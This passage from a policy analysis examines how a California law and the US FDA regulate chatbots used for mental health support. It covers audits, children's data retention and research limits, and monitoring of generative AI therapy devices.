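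The law also forbids chatbots to discourage children from taking health concerns to a professional or suitable adult, or to encourage reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. These rules are meant to stop chatbots from replacing human help, but an auditor can check compliance by reading what the chatbot writes. Audits must describe how operators tested their protective measures, but they need not show whether any child reached care. The full audit reports are confidential, and the public gets a summary. According to a California Legislature analysis, a June 2026 version of the bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the enacted law does not.

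The law may even obstruct research on teenagers. In certain cases, such as after alerting a parent, operators must keep chats for at least three years if the chats indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. But from July 2027, operators may use or share a child's personal information only to provide a requested service, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations. Research isn't on that list, so linking children's chats to clinic records could be unlawful unless it counts as protecting safety. Data donation might still be possible, because the law doesn't stop parents from requesting their child's data.

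### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device according to what its maker intends it to do. According to a presentation by the FDA (2025), an app that sends motivational tips, for example, is not a device. The agency intends not to enforce its rules for an app that teaches a daily coping skill to patients with diagnosed anxiety, but it does regulate an app that delivers computerised behavioural therapy alongside a clinician's care.

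A general-purpose assistant that makes no medical claims can therefore stay outside these rules, even if many people confide in it. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) objects that language models regularly function as mental health tools whatever their label, and that many developers choose words such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid regulation. In January 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Boubker (2026), in *Digital health policy*, describes the updated guidance as also addressing AI chatbots. Such guidance mainly determines which products count as devices, and it doesn't create a register of what happens to their users.

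The FDA may ask for more from products that count as devices. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that the agency had not yet cleared any mental health tool that used generative AI, and that its advisers wanted continuous monitoring of such tools. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects new diagnostic devices of this type to need special controls, and notes that the agency was reviewing public comments after the 1 December 2025 deadline.

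The advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with major depression who don't want traditional therapy. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that they hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight. Monitoring of such a product could easily cover only wrong answers and missed crises, but the FDA could also require the maker to record whether patients who had refused therapy later accepted it, and whether those who were still depressed after six months had seen anyone about it. The maker of a prescription product would know who its patients were and who had prescribed it, so it could collect this information far more easily than the company behind a free assistant.
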